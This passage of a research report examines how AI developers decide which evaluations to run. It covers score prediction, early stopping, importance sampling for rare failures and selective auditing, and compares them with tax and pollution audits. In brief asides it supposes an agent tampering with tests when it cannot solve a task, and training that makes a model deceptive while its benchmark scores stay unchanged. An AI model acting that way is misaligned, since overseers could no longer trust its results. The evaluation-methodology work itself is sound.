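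Traders were also betting on a clear yes-or-no question, whether a study would replicate, though the answer depended heavily on the definition of success. Holzmeister and colleagues also tried counting a study as replicated if the new effect was close enough to the original, given the uncertainty in both. Nine of the 12 lowest-priced studies met that standard and only six of the 12 highest-priced ones did, partly because an imprecise original result is hard to contradict. Many AI evaluations produce a score on a scale, so a developer would have to fix the passing score before trading began, or pay for forecasts of the score itself.

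Also, no one had to use the 26 results to decide whether to release a product. The teams could take 21 months, and a poor estimate of the replication rate would not have put the public at risk. A developer usually has much less time, and the failures that matter most to it may be far rarer than failed replications. If one of 17 unselected tests would reveal a dangerous flaw, a random draw of two of those tests would miss it 88% of the time.

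## How well AI test results can be predicted

Forecasts of whether social science findings would replicate were right about 70% of the time. AI test results may be easier to predict, because developers run the same models on many similar tests and usually know some of a model's other scores. If the predictions were good enough, a developer could use them instead of running the test. Researchers have measured how large the errors are when forecasts use a model's other scores, the first part of a run, or only a written description of the test.

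### Predicting a score from other scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected benchmark scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards. Their main table, from May 2026, covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%) contain a score. They built a program called BenchPress to fill in the rest.

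BenchPress first rescales percentage scores so that differences near 0 or 100 count for more. A rise from 95 to 98, for example, counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 53. It then takes the overall average and adjusts it for how well the model usually does and how hard the benchmark usually is. Finally, it corrects for models that are better at some kinds of test than others. Each model and each benchmark has two numbers, and the correction is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. These numbers are the ones that best fit the published scores, with a penalty for large values.

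Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding half of each model's known scores and having it predict them. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. BenchPress predicted the hidden scores more accurately when it described each model with two numbers rather than one or three. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

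The paper's most practical suggestion is to run five benchmarks and predict the rest. The best five covered science questions, general knowledge, programming contests and abstract puzzles, and they reduced the median error to 3.93 points. But this median includes the five known scores, which are as much as 16% of the total and are counted as predictions with no error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the five using the same table on which they measured the error, and they warn against reading the result as an estimate for new data.

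A more realistic test covered 27 models, with each model's scores predicted using only models released before it. The median error was 4.83 points with five of the new model's scores revealed and 2.57 with ten. But the revealed scores again count as having no error, which can greatly lower the median for models with few scores. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so when ten count as having no error, the median is the smallest error among the other 11. Grok 3 Beta's reported error was 0.5 points, compared with 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79 scores.

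Zeng and Papailiopoulos also trained a second program to estimate when a prediction is reliable enough to skip the test. The estimate is based on how much other prediction methods disagree and how much data the table contains about the model, the benchmark and others like them. For the fifth of predictions rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. Across all predictions, however, the intervals meant to contain the true score 90% of the time were about 27 points wide. Suppose a developer will run an expensive human trial if a model scores 50 or more on a screening test, and the predicted score is 40. An interval of that width would run from about 26 to 54, so the developer couldn't rule out needing the trial.

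### The scores that nobody published

All of these error figures come from published scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list this among the problems with their data, since popular models and benchmarks are over-represented and the gaps are not random. They accept the problem because using only controlled data would leave too few scores. Many gaps have harmless causes, such as nobody having run an old model on a new benchmark. But a developer may also have withheld a disappointing score, or skipped a test because it expected to learn nothing new.

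Hiding published scores at random shows how well BenchPress predicts published scores, but not how well it predicts the 8,568 empty cells, the ones a developer would want to fill. Because more than half of the table is empty, the published scores can't put a useful upper limit on the median error for the whole table.

The errors are probably larger in the empty cells than in the cells with known scores. BenchPress did worse when the researchers removed some of a benchmark's known scores, and worse again when they removed the models most similar to the one it was predicting. Its median error fell from 4.92 points to 3.83 under one of the strictest filters they tried for removing rarely tested models and benchmarks, and most of the empty cells are in that rarely tested part of the table. Running the benchmarks for a random sample of the empty cells would measure the error directly, at least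 for models that are still available.

### Stopping a run once the result seems clear

A developer can also stop a test partway through, when the result looks obvious. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which may take dozens of steps to finish a task. After each step, one program estimates the chance that the agent will succeed and another the chance that it will fail. They use clues such as error messages, repeated actions and, where a correct solution is available, how closely the agent's work resembles it. If either estimate reaches a set threshold, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted result.

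The researchers had more than 21,000 runs by 75 agents on three benchmarks. They trained the programs on all but one agent, then used them to predict the remaining agent's results. Since the researchers knew how every run ended, they could check every prediction, including those for runs that EarlyEval would have cut short.

On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 95%, EarlyEval stopped 35% of runs and gave the correct result for 95% of those. This saved 26% of the steps and changed each agent's success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. About 1.7% of all runs received the wrong result.

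The reliability of the probabilities depended on how familiar the agent was. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The table shows how often predictions were right on SWE-bench Verified, where every agent used the same scaffold. For TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, it shows how often they were right when the training data contained no runs with the agent's scaffold.

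| Threshold | SWE-bench: success | SWE-bench: failure | TerminalBench, new scaffold: success | TerminalBench, new scaffold: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 88% | 87% | 61% | 87% |
| 85% | 91% | 91% | 69% | 92% |
| 95% | 94% | 97% | 66% | 93% |

With a new scaffold, predictions of success were badly overconfident, although they covered fewer than 1% of runs at the 95% threshold. Shi and colleagues therefore used only the failure predictions when they ranked agents on TerminalBench and a third benchmark, Toolathlon. A wrong failure prediction counts a success as a failure, so using only these predictions can only lower an agent's score. One of the three best agents on TerminalBench scored 4.6 points too low in one version of the experiment. Even on SWE-bench Verified, where EarlyEval used both kinds of prediction, the top three agents scored slightly too low, while the average agent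 scored 0.8 points too high.

That is the wrong direction for a test of dangerous capabilities, where the strongest agents matter most. This may happen because strong agents recover from setbacks that defeated the weaker agents in the training data. Stopping a run early also hides what the agent would have done next. For example, an agent that can't solve a task honestly might try to tamper with the tests, which a safety tester would want to see even if the agent fails the task.

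Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for repeated tests during development and advise against it for final published scores. It needs a set of finished runs on the same benchmark, so it doesn't work on a new benchmark.

### Forecasts from a description

When a test is new, a forecaster may have only its plan to work from. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,290 published results for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They wrote a description of each test without its name or results, then asked other language models to predict the score. The best forecaster, GPT-5, was off by nearly 15 points on average. A forecaster who always guessed the average score would have been off by 21 points on the older results and 23 on the newer ones. Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions and were off by 19.6 points, more than GPT-5 was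 on the same tests.

Some of these results may have been in GPT-5's training data, so the researchers also collected 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. GPT-5's average error on these was 15.0 points, about the same as before. With access to a search tool, it predicted that the study itself would find an average error of 16.0 points, close to the 14.7 measured on the older results.

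Forecasts were less useful for tests with several dependent steps, because the forecasters often underestimated how much mistakes add up. Forecasts with higher stated confidence tended to have smaller errors. On the newly released results, the 23 forecasts in which GPT-5 expressed most confidence were off by 9.3 points on average. Park and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the stated confidence levels are well calibrated.

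A developer choosing between two safeguards may only need to know which one will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas, such as two ways to bypass a model's safeguards, would win on more benchmarks. Without special training, leading models did no better than chance. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers, it chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On 45 harder pairs about language models, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for majority votes of five experienced researchers.

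Nearly all of these ideas came from published papers, and researchers are more likely to publish a method that worked. Wen and colleagues checked that the system wasn't just favouring newer ideas. They also tested it on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right (64%). That test is more relevant to a developer considering something nobody has tried, but it is too small to be strong evidence, since someone flipping a coin would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues report how often the system was right, but not whether it was more reliable when it was more confident.

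*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models and human experts on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14–26% correctly and human experts about 20%. Both groups also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Human experts were right about 80% of the time on results they rated highly predictable and about 5% of the time on results they rated unpredictable. Models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

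A developer that let such a model decide which tests were safe to skip would therefore do no better than one that skipped tests at random. An expert's judgement would be much more useful, though even the most confident experts were wrong one time in five. The models in the study included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, and newer ones may judge themselves better. Natural science experiments may also be harder to predict than AI tests.

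BenchPress was better at identifying which of its predictions were reliable because its second program learned from the size of earlier errors, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate themselves. A developer could build a similar program from its own past forecasts and results, as long as these included some tests it would otherwise have skipped.

### Research agents that choose their own tests

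Automated research systems can choose tests as well as run them. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* reports a controlled experiment on how Agent Laboratory, an open-source automated research system, chooses benchmarks. The researchers created 20 benchmark datasets for one task and let the system decide which ones to use. It made an explicit choice in 945 of 1,000 runs. It picked from the first four benchmarks on the list in more than 700 runs under each of two sets of instructions.

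Stopping near the top of the list looks like a crude shortcut rather than a search for flattering results. It would cause no bias if the order of the list were unrelated to the results. But people often list tests from easiest to hardest, in which case stopping early would make a model look better than it is. Shuffling the list before each run would remove this problem, but it wouldn't stop an agent from choosing tests by their expected results. Checking for that would require a separate experiment that varied the expected results while keeping the order random.

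### What these errors mean for safety tests

An error of four or five points may be acceptable for a rough estimate of a model's mathematical ability, but it is much too large for predicting rare failures. If one model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts and its successor does so once in 100, the successor complies ten times as often, but its safety score is only 0.9 points lower. The median error is also a poor measure of how bad the worst predictions are, because it would stay the same if the largest 40% of errors tripled.

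Methods that predict a model's score from its other scores can also miss newly trained behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model on a narrow task and its scores on the five chosen benchmarks don't change. BenchPress would make the same predictions for every other benchmark as before, even if the training had made the model deceptive. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that they can't reliably predict scores for a model whose pattern of abilities is unlike that of any other model in the table. They also point out that running a benchmark can show where a model fails, which a predicted average can't.

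Their table contains one general safety benchmark, and its scores were the hardest to infer from any other single benchmark. Its strongest correlation was 0.62, with a coding test, while the median benchmark's strongest correlation was 0.97. This is only one benchmark, and some of the high correlations rest on as few as five models. In Park and colleagues' study, GPT-5's forecasts of 63 safety test results were off by 15.8 points on average, only slightly more than for other subjects, and had a correlation of 0.74 with the true scores. These were also published results for two older models, so they don't show how well anyone could forecast the results of tests that developers leave out.

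Forecasts of this quality could still save a developer money if it combined them with random selection. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average score across a large set of safety tests, and its forecasts also have a correlation of 0.74 with the results. If it rescales the forecasts properly and uses them in the difference estimator, the variance falls to 1 − 0.74², or about 45%, of what it would be without forecasts. A random sample of 45 tests would then give about as accurate an estimate as 100 tests without forecasts. Worse forecasts would reduce this saving but wouldn't bias the estimate.

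## Experiments that choose probes by prediction and reweight the results

The difference estimator uses forecasts to improve the estimate from a random sample. Testers can also use forecasts earlier, to give some probes a higher chance of running, as long as they record each probe's chance and weight the results to match. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers, language models that rarely fail, AI decisions that people check, and the internal components of a model.

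### Active testing

Kossen and colleagues studied programs that sort images into categories. Running a program on an image takes almost no effort, but checking its answer may require an expert to label the image. A tester with a small labelling budget might choose the images that the program is least sure about. These tend to be harder than average, so the program's error would look too high. The overstatement is greater for overconfident programs, so the tester could also prefer the less accurate program.

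Active testing draws the images at random instead, but with unequal chances. Before each draw, a second program predicts how large an error the first will make on each remaining image, and each image's chance of selection is proportional to that prediction. If there are N images and the tester will label M of them, an image that had a chance q when it came up at step m gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

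An image with an average chance of being drawn gets a weight of 1. If the tester labels ten of 100 images, the first image drawn gets a weight of 0.55 if its chance was 2%, twice the average, and 1.91 if its chance was 0.5%, half the average. The second program can learn from each new label without biasing the estimate, because the weights use each image's chance at the time it was drawn.

If the second program predicted every error perfectly, a single labelled image would give the exact average. Real predictions are much worse, but active testing still needed about a quarter as many labels as plain random sampling to reach the same accuracy on two simpler image collections, and about half as many on a harder one with 100 categories.

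The predictions should come from a different program than the one being tested. Kossen and colleagues trained a neural network on only 250 examples and used its own uncertainty to choose test images. The resulting estimates were worse than those from random sampling. If the network is confidently wrong about an image, that image has a tiny chance of being selected and gets a huge weight if it is. A random forest, a simpler program that makes different mistakes, worked best in that experiment. Kossen and colleagues also gave every image a minimum chance of selection, which limits the weights.

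### Importance sampling for rare failures

The potential savings are larger when failures are rare. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model fails on a set of 100,000 prompts, all equally likely in use. A particular number appears in 1,000 of the prompts, and the model fails on 90 of those. It also fails on 10 of the other 99,000, so the true failure rate is 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain one failure on average, and 37% of the time it would contain none.

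With importance sampling, the developer can favour the risky prompts and correct for it afterwards. Let P be a prompt's probability in ordinary use, Q its probability in each of the developer's draws, and y its result, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. For n draws,

estimate = (1/n) × sum, over the draws, of y × P/Q

Suppose the developer takes half its draws from the 1,000 risky prompts and half from the full set. Each risky prompt is now 50.5 times as likely to be drawn as before, and each of the others is half as likely, so a failure on a risky prompt counts as 1/50.5 of a failure and a failure on any other prompt counts as two. In 1,000 draws the developer finds about 45 failures on risky prompts, which add 0.9 to the weighted sum, and an average of 0.05 failures on the others, which add 0.1. The weighted total is 1 failure in 1,000 draws, which matches the true rate.

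Taking some draws from the ordinary distribution, which statisticians call defensive mixing, caps the weights. If half the draws are ordinary, no weight can exceed 2, and if a tenth are, no weight can exceed 10. The table shows what happens in this example as the share of ordinary draws falls.

| Share of ordinary draws | Failures found in 1,000 draws | Largest weight | Average estimate | Standard error |
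|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.10 points |
| 50% | 45 | 2 | 0.10% | 0.05 points |
| 10% | 81 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.10 points |
| 1% | 89 | 100 | 0.10% | 0.32 points |
| 0% | 90 | No valid weight for most prompts | 0.09% | 0.01 points |

With 10% ordinary draws, the developer finds 81 times as many failures as a plain random sample would, but measures the failure rate no more accurately. With 1% ordinary draws, about 999 samples in 1,000 give an estimate close to 0.09%. In the remaining one, a failure on an ordinary prompt adds ten percentage points to the estimate, 100 times the true rate. The developer would probably never see such a sample and would have no reason to doubt the lower figure. With no ordinary draws, the estimate looks the most precise of the five but is too low on average.

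Red-teaming resembles the last row, except that red-teamers usually know neither P nor Q. They could find the same 90 failures whether the other 99,000 prompts contained no failures or 1,000.

### Results from 2026

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to school mathematics problems. They varied the names and numbers in nine problem templates to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all fairly small models. The failures were heavily concentrated. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7.

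Their program starts by drawing all versions equally often. It looks at which names and numbers appear in the failures, draws those more often in the next round, and repeats this ten times. It then mixes in 10%, 30% or 50% ordinary draws. In most cases the method needed less than half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision. In some cases it saved almost nothing, mainly where failures were more common and less concentrated.

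The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. The model answered each problem 16 times and failed if the majority vote was wrong. With four answers, the saving on that template was at most 1.3-fold. Majority voting removes occasional slips but leaves systematic errors, which are easier to target. Most users get a single answer, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well in that case.

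On a template tested with all three models, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.033% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct 0.061%. All three would score nearly 100% on an ordinary benchmark, but even the lowest of these failure rates is 25 times the 0.001% allowed under "five nines" reliability.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a failure. They generate many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished responses by how likely each seems to end in failure. They then give every group about the same number of continuations by copying responses in small groups and dropping some in large ones. If a group that carries 2% of the total probability gets 100 continuations, each carries 0.02%.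 The estimate is the total probability carried by the responses that end in failure. It is unbiased however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less accurate.

On one prompt, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 responses. The best grouping needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, while grouping responses only by how toxic they already looked needed more than twice as many. Over 40 runs, the average estimate from the best grouping was within 4% of the reference rate, but the standard deviation between runs was larger than the reference rate. The reference rate could also easily be wrong by a quarter, because it came from about a million direct samples, which at that rate would contain only 13 failures.

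Weighted ensemble sampling can give better estimates than rival methods if the developer later widens its definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues tested this on another prompt, with a wider definition that raised the true failure rate more than sixfold. Estimates from the old samples were within about 14% of the new rate. Two rival methods that had concentrated on the narrower definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely drawn the responses that now counted as failures.

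In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate much rarer events by sampling from an altered copy of the model that produces them more often. The weights can become very large, because the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, the words or parts of words that the model generates one at a time. If the copy gives each token of a 100-token response 90% of its original probability, the weight is about 38,000. Yang and colleagues therefore penalize the copy for moving too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation used to make the copy. They chose events that concerned the presence of particular tokens because they could check the true probabilities.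 With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That margin is wide, but direct sampling would need at least ten million responses to expect one such event.

A developer may accept some bias in an estimate if it requires much less testing. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) describe such a method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to avoid a security mistake when writing code. Samples of 2,000 attempts usually contained no mistakes either before or after training, which puts both rates below about 0.15% but doesn't show whether the training helped. Measuring both rates directly took a few hundred thousand attempts and showed that the training had helped. ALE instead measures the failure rate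 in an altered version of the model where mistakes are common, then extrapolates to the unaltered model. With about 1,000 checked attempts per estimate, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

The extrapolation can be wrong if the failure rate doesn't follow the expected curve. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance weights on the same failures. The weights were more accurate for short pieces of code, where the mistake took a single form. For longer code, where it took several forms, the estimates were sometimes badly wrong because the altered model didn't always produce every form.

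An estimator can be unbiased in theory and still return zero almost every time. Parulekar and Liu (2026) examine this problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using small models with one to four layers. For events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that triggered the event, so it returned zero. A method that works on the model's internal activity avoided this but tended to overestimate. That method scored best when they penalized underestimates heavily, while their own, less biased method often scored better when they penalized both kinds of error equally. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, an underestimate would usually be the more dangerous error, so the developer should choose its estimator with that in mind.

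### Selective auditing

Weighted random checks can also limit errors while a system is in use. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that makes a stream of decisions and gives each a confidence score. An auditor checks every decision that scores below a threshold, plus a random share of the rest. The aim is to check as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of the AI's errors left unchecked close to a target, such as 10%. Without useful scores, a company would have to audit a random 90% of decisions to meet that target.

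In the simplest version, the threshold moves each time an audit finds an error. Suppose each confident decision has a 10% chance of a spot check, and the step size, which controls how fast the threshold moves, is 0.02. If a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises by 0.16, because that error represents about ten, nine of which went unseen. An error found below the threshold, where the auditor checks every decision, lowers the threshold by only 0.002.

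Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors left unchecked, calculated from expected counts, differs from the target by at most

(1/step size + 1/spot-check chance) / expected number of errors

In this example the limit is 60 divided by the expected number of errors. That is six percentage points with 1,000 errors but 60 points with 100, which is useless for a target of 10%. The proof doesn't depend on accurate confidence scores, so bad scores lead to more audits, not to more missed errors in the long run. It does assume that the auditor is always right. The target applies to the share of the AI's errors that are missed, not to the share of all decisions that are wrong. If the AI gets 30% of decisions wrong and a tenth of those errors are missed, 3% of all final decisions will be wrong.

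One experiment used 7,040 model responses to unsafe requests, and people had rated about 30% of the responses unsafe. GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and the confidence score was the share of "safe" votes. The share of unsafe responses that escaped review was close to the target. On a smaller set of 1,361 responses, about 290 of them unsafe, two of the three methods let slightly more unsafe responses escape review than the target allowed. This is consistent with a guarantee that weakens when there are few errors.

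### Ablations that nobody ran

Researchers who study how models work internally face a severe version of the selection problem. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, replace one component's activity with its activity on a different prompt, and measure how much the output changes. Each component needs its own run, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion candidates for a single long prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

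Attribution patching predicts all the effects at once. It calculates a gradient, which shows how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each component, and multiplies it by the change that patching would make. This takes only two runs of the model and one backward pass. Researchers then patch the components with the largest predicted effects. This reveals any overestimates, but components whose effects the gradient underestimated go untested.

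Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of such misses. First, a component's effect may be saturated, so that a small change to the component barely alters the output even though a large change would. Second, a component may push the output in opposite directions by different routes. If its two effects are +10 and −9, overestimating the size of the second by 10% makes the total look like 0.1 instead of 1. Their improved method recalculates the step where saturation is most common, and repeats the gradient calculation with each layer's contribution removed in turn.

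Since this still can't rule out a miss, they check the components that the method ranked low by patching random subsets of them. Every component has the same known chance of being in a subset. For each component, they compare the average effect of patching the subsets that include it with the average effect of patching those that don't. If each subset contained 10% of the components, 1,000 runs would include each component about 100 times. They use these comparisons to calculate an upper confidence limit on the largest effect that the ranking missed.

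The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up. Two safeguards that back each other up would violate this assumption, because removing one changes nothing unless the other is also removed, in which case everything gets through. Subsets containing 10% of the components would include both only about 1% of the time, so the average effect of each could look small.

Researchers have since tried to predict which estimates are wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give an example from GPT-2 in which a component had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by its gradient, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 by gradient would have missed it. Their score, which estimates the gradient's error from how quickly the gradient changes, correctly flagged this component. On another small model, the score flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of the estimates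 that were wrong by more than half.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use part of the testing budget for a random sample, grouping components by predicted effect and drawing the same number from each group. They patch the sampled components to measure the prediction errors, shift every untested prediction by the median error, and use the rest of the budget to test the components with the largest predicted effects. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the whole budget on the largest predicted effects. The method is similar to the difference estimator, but using the median makes it less sensitive to a few large errors and also makes it biased.

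Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts and correcting for it. They warn that this correction can make estimates worse if the earlier measurements came mostly from components with large predicted effects. When they had only such measurements, they used them to decide what to test next but not to correct the untested predictions.

### What the average refers to

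Kim and colleagues could calculate their weights because they had defined the full set of problems and given each version the same probability. Users may send a different mix of prompts. If the risky prompts made up 5% of use rather than 1%, the failure rate in the example with 100,000 prompts would be 0.46% instead of 0.1%. The developer could reweight its existing results for the new mix, but only if it knew that mix.

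A tester can often write down a distribution for the probes within a single evaluation, but there is no obvious distribution over a list of different evaluations, such as a biology trial, a hacking test and a test for deception. The developer could count every evaluation equally, but the failure rate would then depend on how it divided up the list. Suppose the model would fail one of ten evaluations, a rate of 10%. If the developer had listed that evaluation as five separate ones, and the model would fail all five, the rate would be 5 out of 14, or 36%. A weighted random sample could estimate either rate without bias, but it can't show which list is the right one to average over.

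## What tax, pollution, financial and election audits show about random selection

Tax agencies can sample from a list of every return filed, but there is no agreed list of AI evaluations to sample from. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can examine only a small share of returns. It has long chosen some because they look suspicious and others at random.

### Two kinds of tax audit

The IRS runs one set of audits to collect money. It scores each return with a formula and is more likely to audit those that probably need a large correction. A separate National Research Program groups taxpayers by income and claimed tax credits, then draws returns at random within each group. Henderson and colleagues put this sample at about 15,000 returns a year, though it has been shrinking. Auditors check the research returns almost line by line, while in the revenue audits they look at specific issues.

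Only the random audits can show how much tax the whole country underpays. Returns with high scores contain more underpayment than others, so applying their average to everyone would give far too high an estimate. Weighting could correct this only if every return had a known, non-zero chance of an audit.

The random audits also keep the scoring formula accurate, because the IRS fits it to results from the random sample rather than only to cases the formula itself selected. An earlier programme covered about 50,000 individual returns roughly every three years, according to *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, by B. Erard & Associates. That programme then lapsed, and Bennett says in *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study* that the IRS relied on audits of 1988 returns for 14 years, including to update its formulas.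 Those audits would not have shown any new kind of tax evasion that spread in the 1990s.

The resulting estimates are large and uncertain. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by GAO, the office that audits government programmes for Congress, puts the difference between what taxpayers owed and what they paid on time at $496 billion a year for 2014–2016. Random selection lets the IRS estimate evasion in returns that nobody audited, but it does not correct for evasion that auditors miss in the returns they examine. The IRS adds a statistical adjustment for this, which raises its estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion, so nearly half of the higher figure comes from a model of what auditors overlook. GAO criticizes the IRS for not having analysed why its auditors miss so much.

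The estimates also take years to produce. The IRS published the figures for 2014–2016 in October 2022. Its projection of $688 billion for 2021 assumes that people were as honest that year as in the earlier audits.

Outsiders also need to be convinced that a draw was random. In *Improving the IRS National Research Program*, Steuerle recounts that the programme attracted attention after the IRS audited two former senior FBI officials whom President Trump had often attacked. He expected nothing to come of the affair. But when an agency makes the draw in private, outsiders can't easily tell whether someone was selected by chance or on purpose.

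### One set of audits for both purposes

Henderson and colleagues asked whether the IRS could collect money and estimate total underpayment with the same audits. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, repeats these steps each year:

1. A program trained on past audits predicts the underpayment on every return.
2. It can reserve some audits for the returns with the highest predictions.
3. It rescales the predictions, using a setting that controls how strongly it will favour high ones.
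4. It sorts returns with similar rescaled predictions into bins.
5. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin at random, then a return from that bin. If three bins had average rescaled predictions of 1, 3 and 6, it would take about 10%, 30% and 60% of its draws from them.
6. Once the results arrive, it divides each one by its inclusion probability to estimate the average underpayment, then retrains on all the results so far.

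Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the IRS's random research audits from 2006 to 2014, because the IRS already had a result for each of those returns. Each year the program chose 600 audits from more than 10,000 returns, using up to 500 pieces of information about each return. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so the program chose at random for the first two years. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different subsets of the returns.

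The table compares five ways to estimate the average underpayment. The first two use the program's predictions, and the other three use the audit results.

| How the program chose audits | Underpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with about 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
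| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for steadier estimates | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The small biases in the last three rows are consistent with chance. The steadier version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found 7% less underpaid tax than always choosing the highest predictions, a difference within the margin of error, so an unbiased estimate cost little revenue. Choosing every audit at random would have found 71% less, and more than half of those audits would have burdened people who owed almost nothing extra.

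The larger drawback was lower precision. The typical error, combining bias and random variation, was about 25% for the steadier version, 19% for always choosing the highest predictions, and only about 10% when the program made a tenth of its choices at random and estimated from its predictions. For a single year, the biased estimates were closer to the truth.

Averaging results over several years would narrow the gap, because it partly cancels random errors but not a consistent bias. More audits would also help. A random sample of 15,000 returns would vary by roughly 3%, about a fifth as much as a sample of 600. Henderson and colleagues also suggest using a model's predictions to make the weighted estimate less variable, as the difference estimator does.

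The researchers consider estimates with no guarantee against bias unacceptable for many public purposes. One practical reason to agree is that they could measure the 16.4% bias only because they had random audits to compare with. An agency that had always audited the cases with the highest predictions would have had no such comparison, and its steady estimates would have looked reliable.

The IRS is now piloting AI models that help choose the returns for its research audits. GAO found in 2024 that the agency had not finished documenting the models' key components and technical specifications. Such gaps matter more when returns have unequal chances of selection, because weighted estimates depend on an accurate record of those chances.

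### Where inspectors' judgement did better

Random checks can be a poor way to enforce rules. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly better than before. The random visits also found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose.

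The experiment both added inspections and took away the regulator's choice of where to send them. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that has a rough idea of how much each factory pollutes and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They estimated the model's main parameters from the experiment. In the model, half the factories receive less than one visit a year at the regulator's discretion, while those it expects to pollute most may receive ten. In simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

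That ratio depends on the model, while the shortage of extreme polluters among the random visits was observed directly. If the ratio is right, replacing a tenth of the regulator's chosen inspections with random ones would lose about 7% of the reduction in pollution. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because the regulator could replace its least promising visits first.

Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Random visits are therefore useful even in a system built on targeting, because the regulator will otherwise rarely inspect a factory it wrongly believes is clean.

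Kang and Silveira make a related case for letting officials decide on punishments. They find that regulators punish similar violations differently because polluters face different compliance costs, not because regulators' preferences differ. Taking away that freedom would raise enforcement costs and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations do the most harm.

Red-teamers looking for flaws to fix are in much the same position as the Gujarat inspectors, and the results there support giving them most of the budget for that work. But the study models a regulator that wants to cut pollution. A developer testing its own AI model may also want a clean record, and the experiment doesn't support using discretion to get one.

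### What auditors may conclude from a sample

Financial auditors can rarely check every invoice. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit evidence, lets them check everything, pick specific items or take a sample. They may pick items that are large, unusual or suspicious, but the results "cannot be projected to the entire population" and give no evidence about the other items. *AS 1105*, from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, has the same rule.

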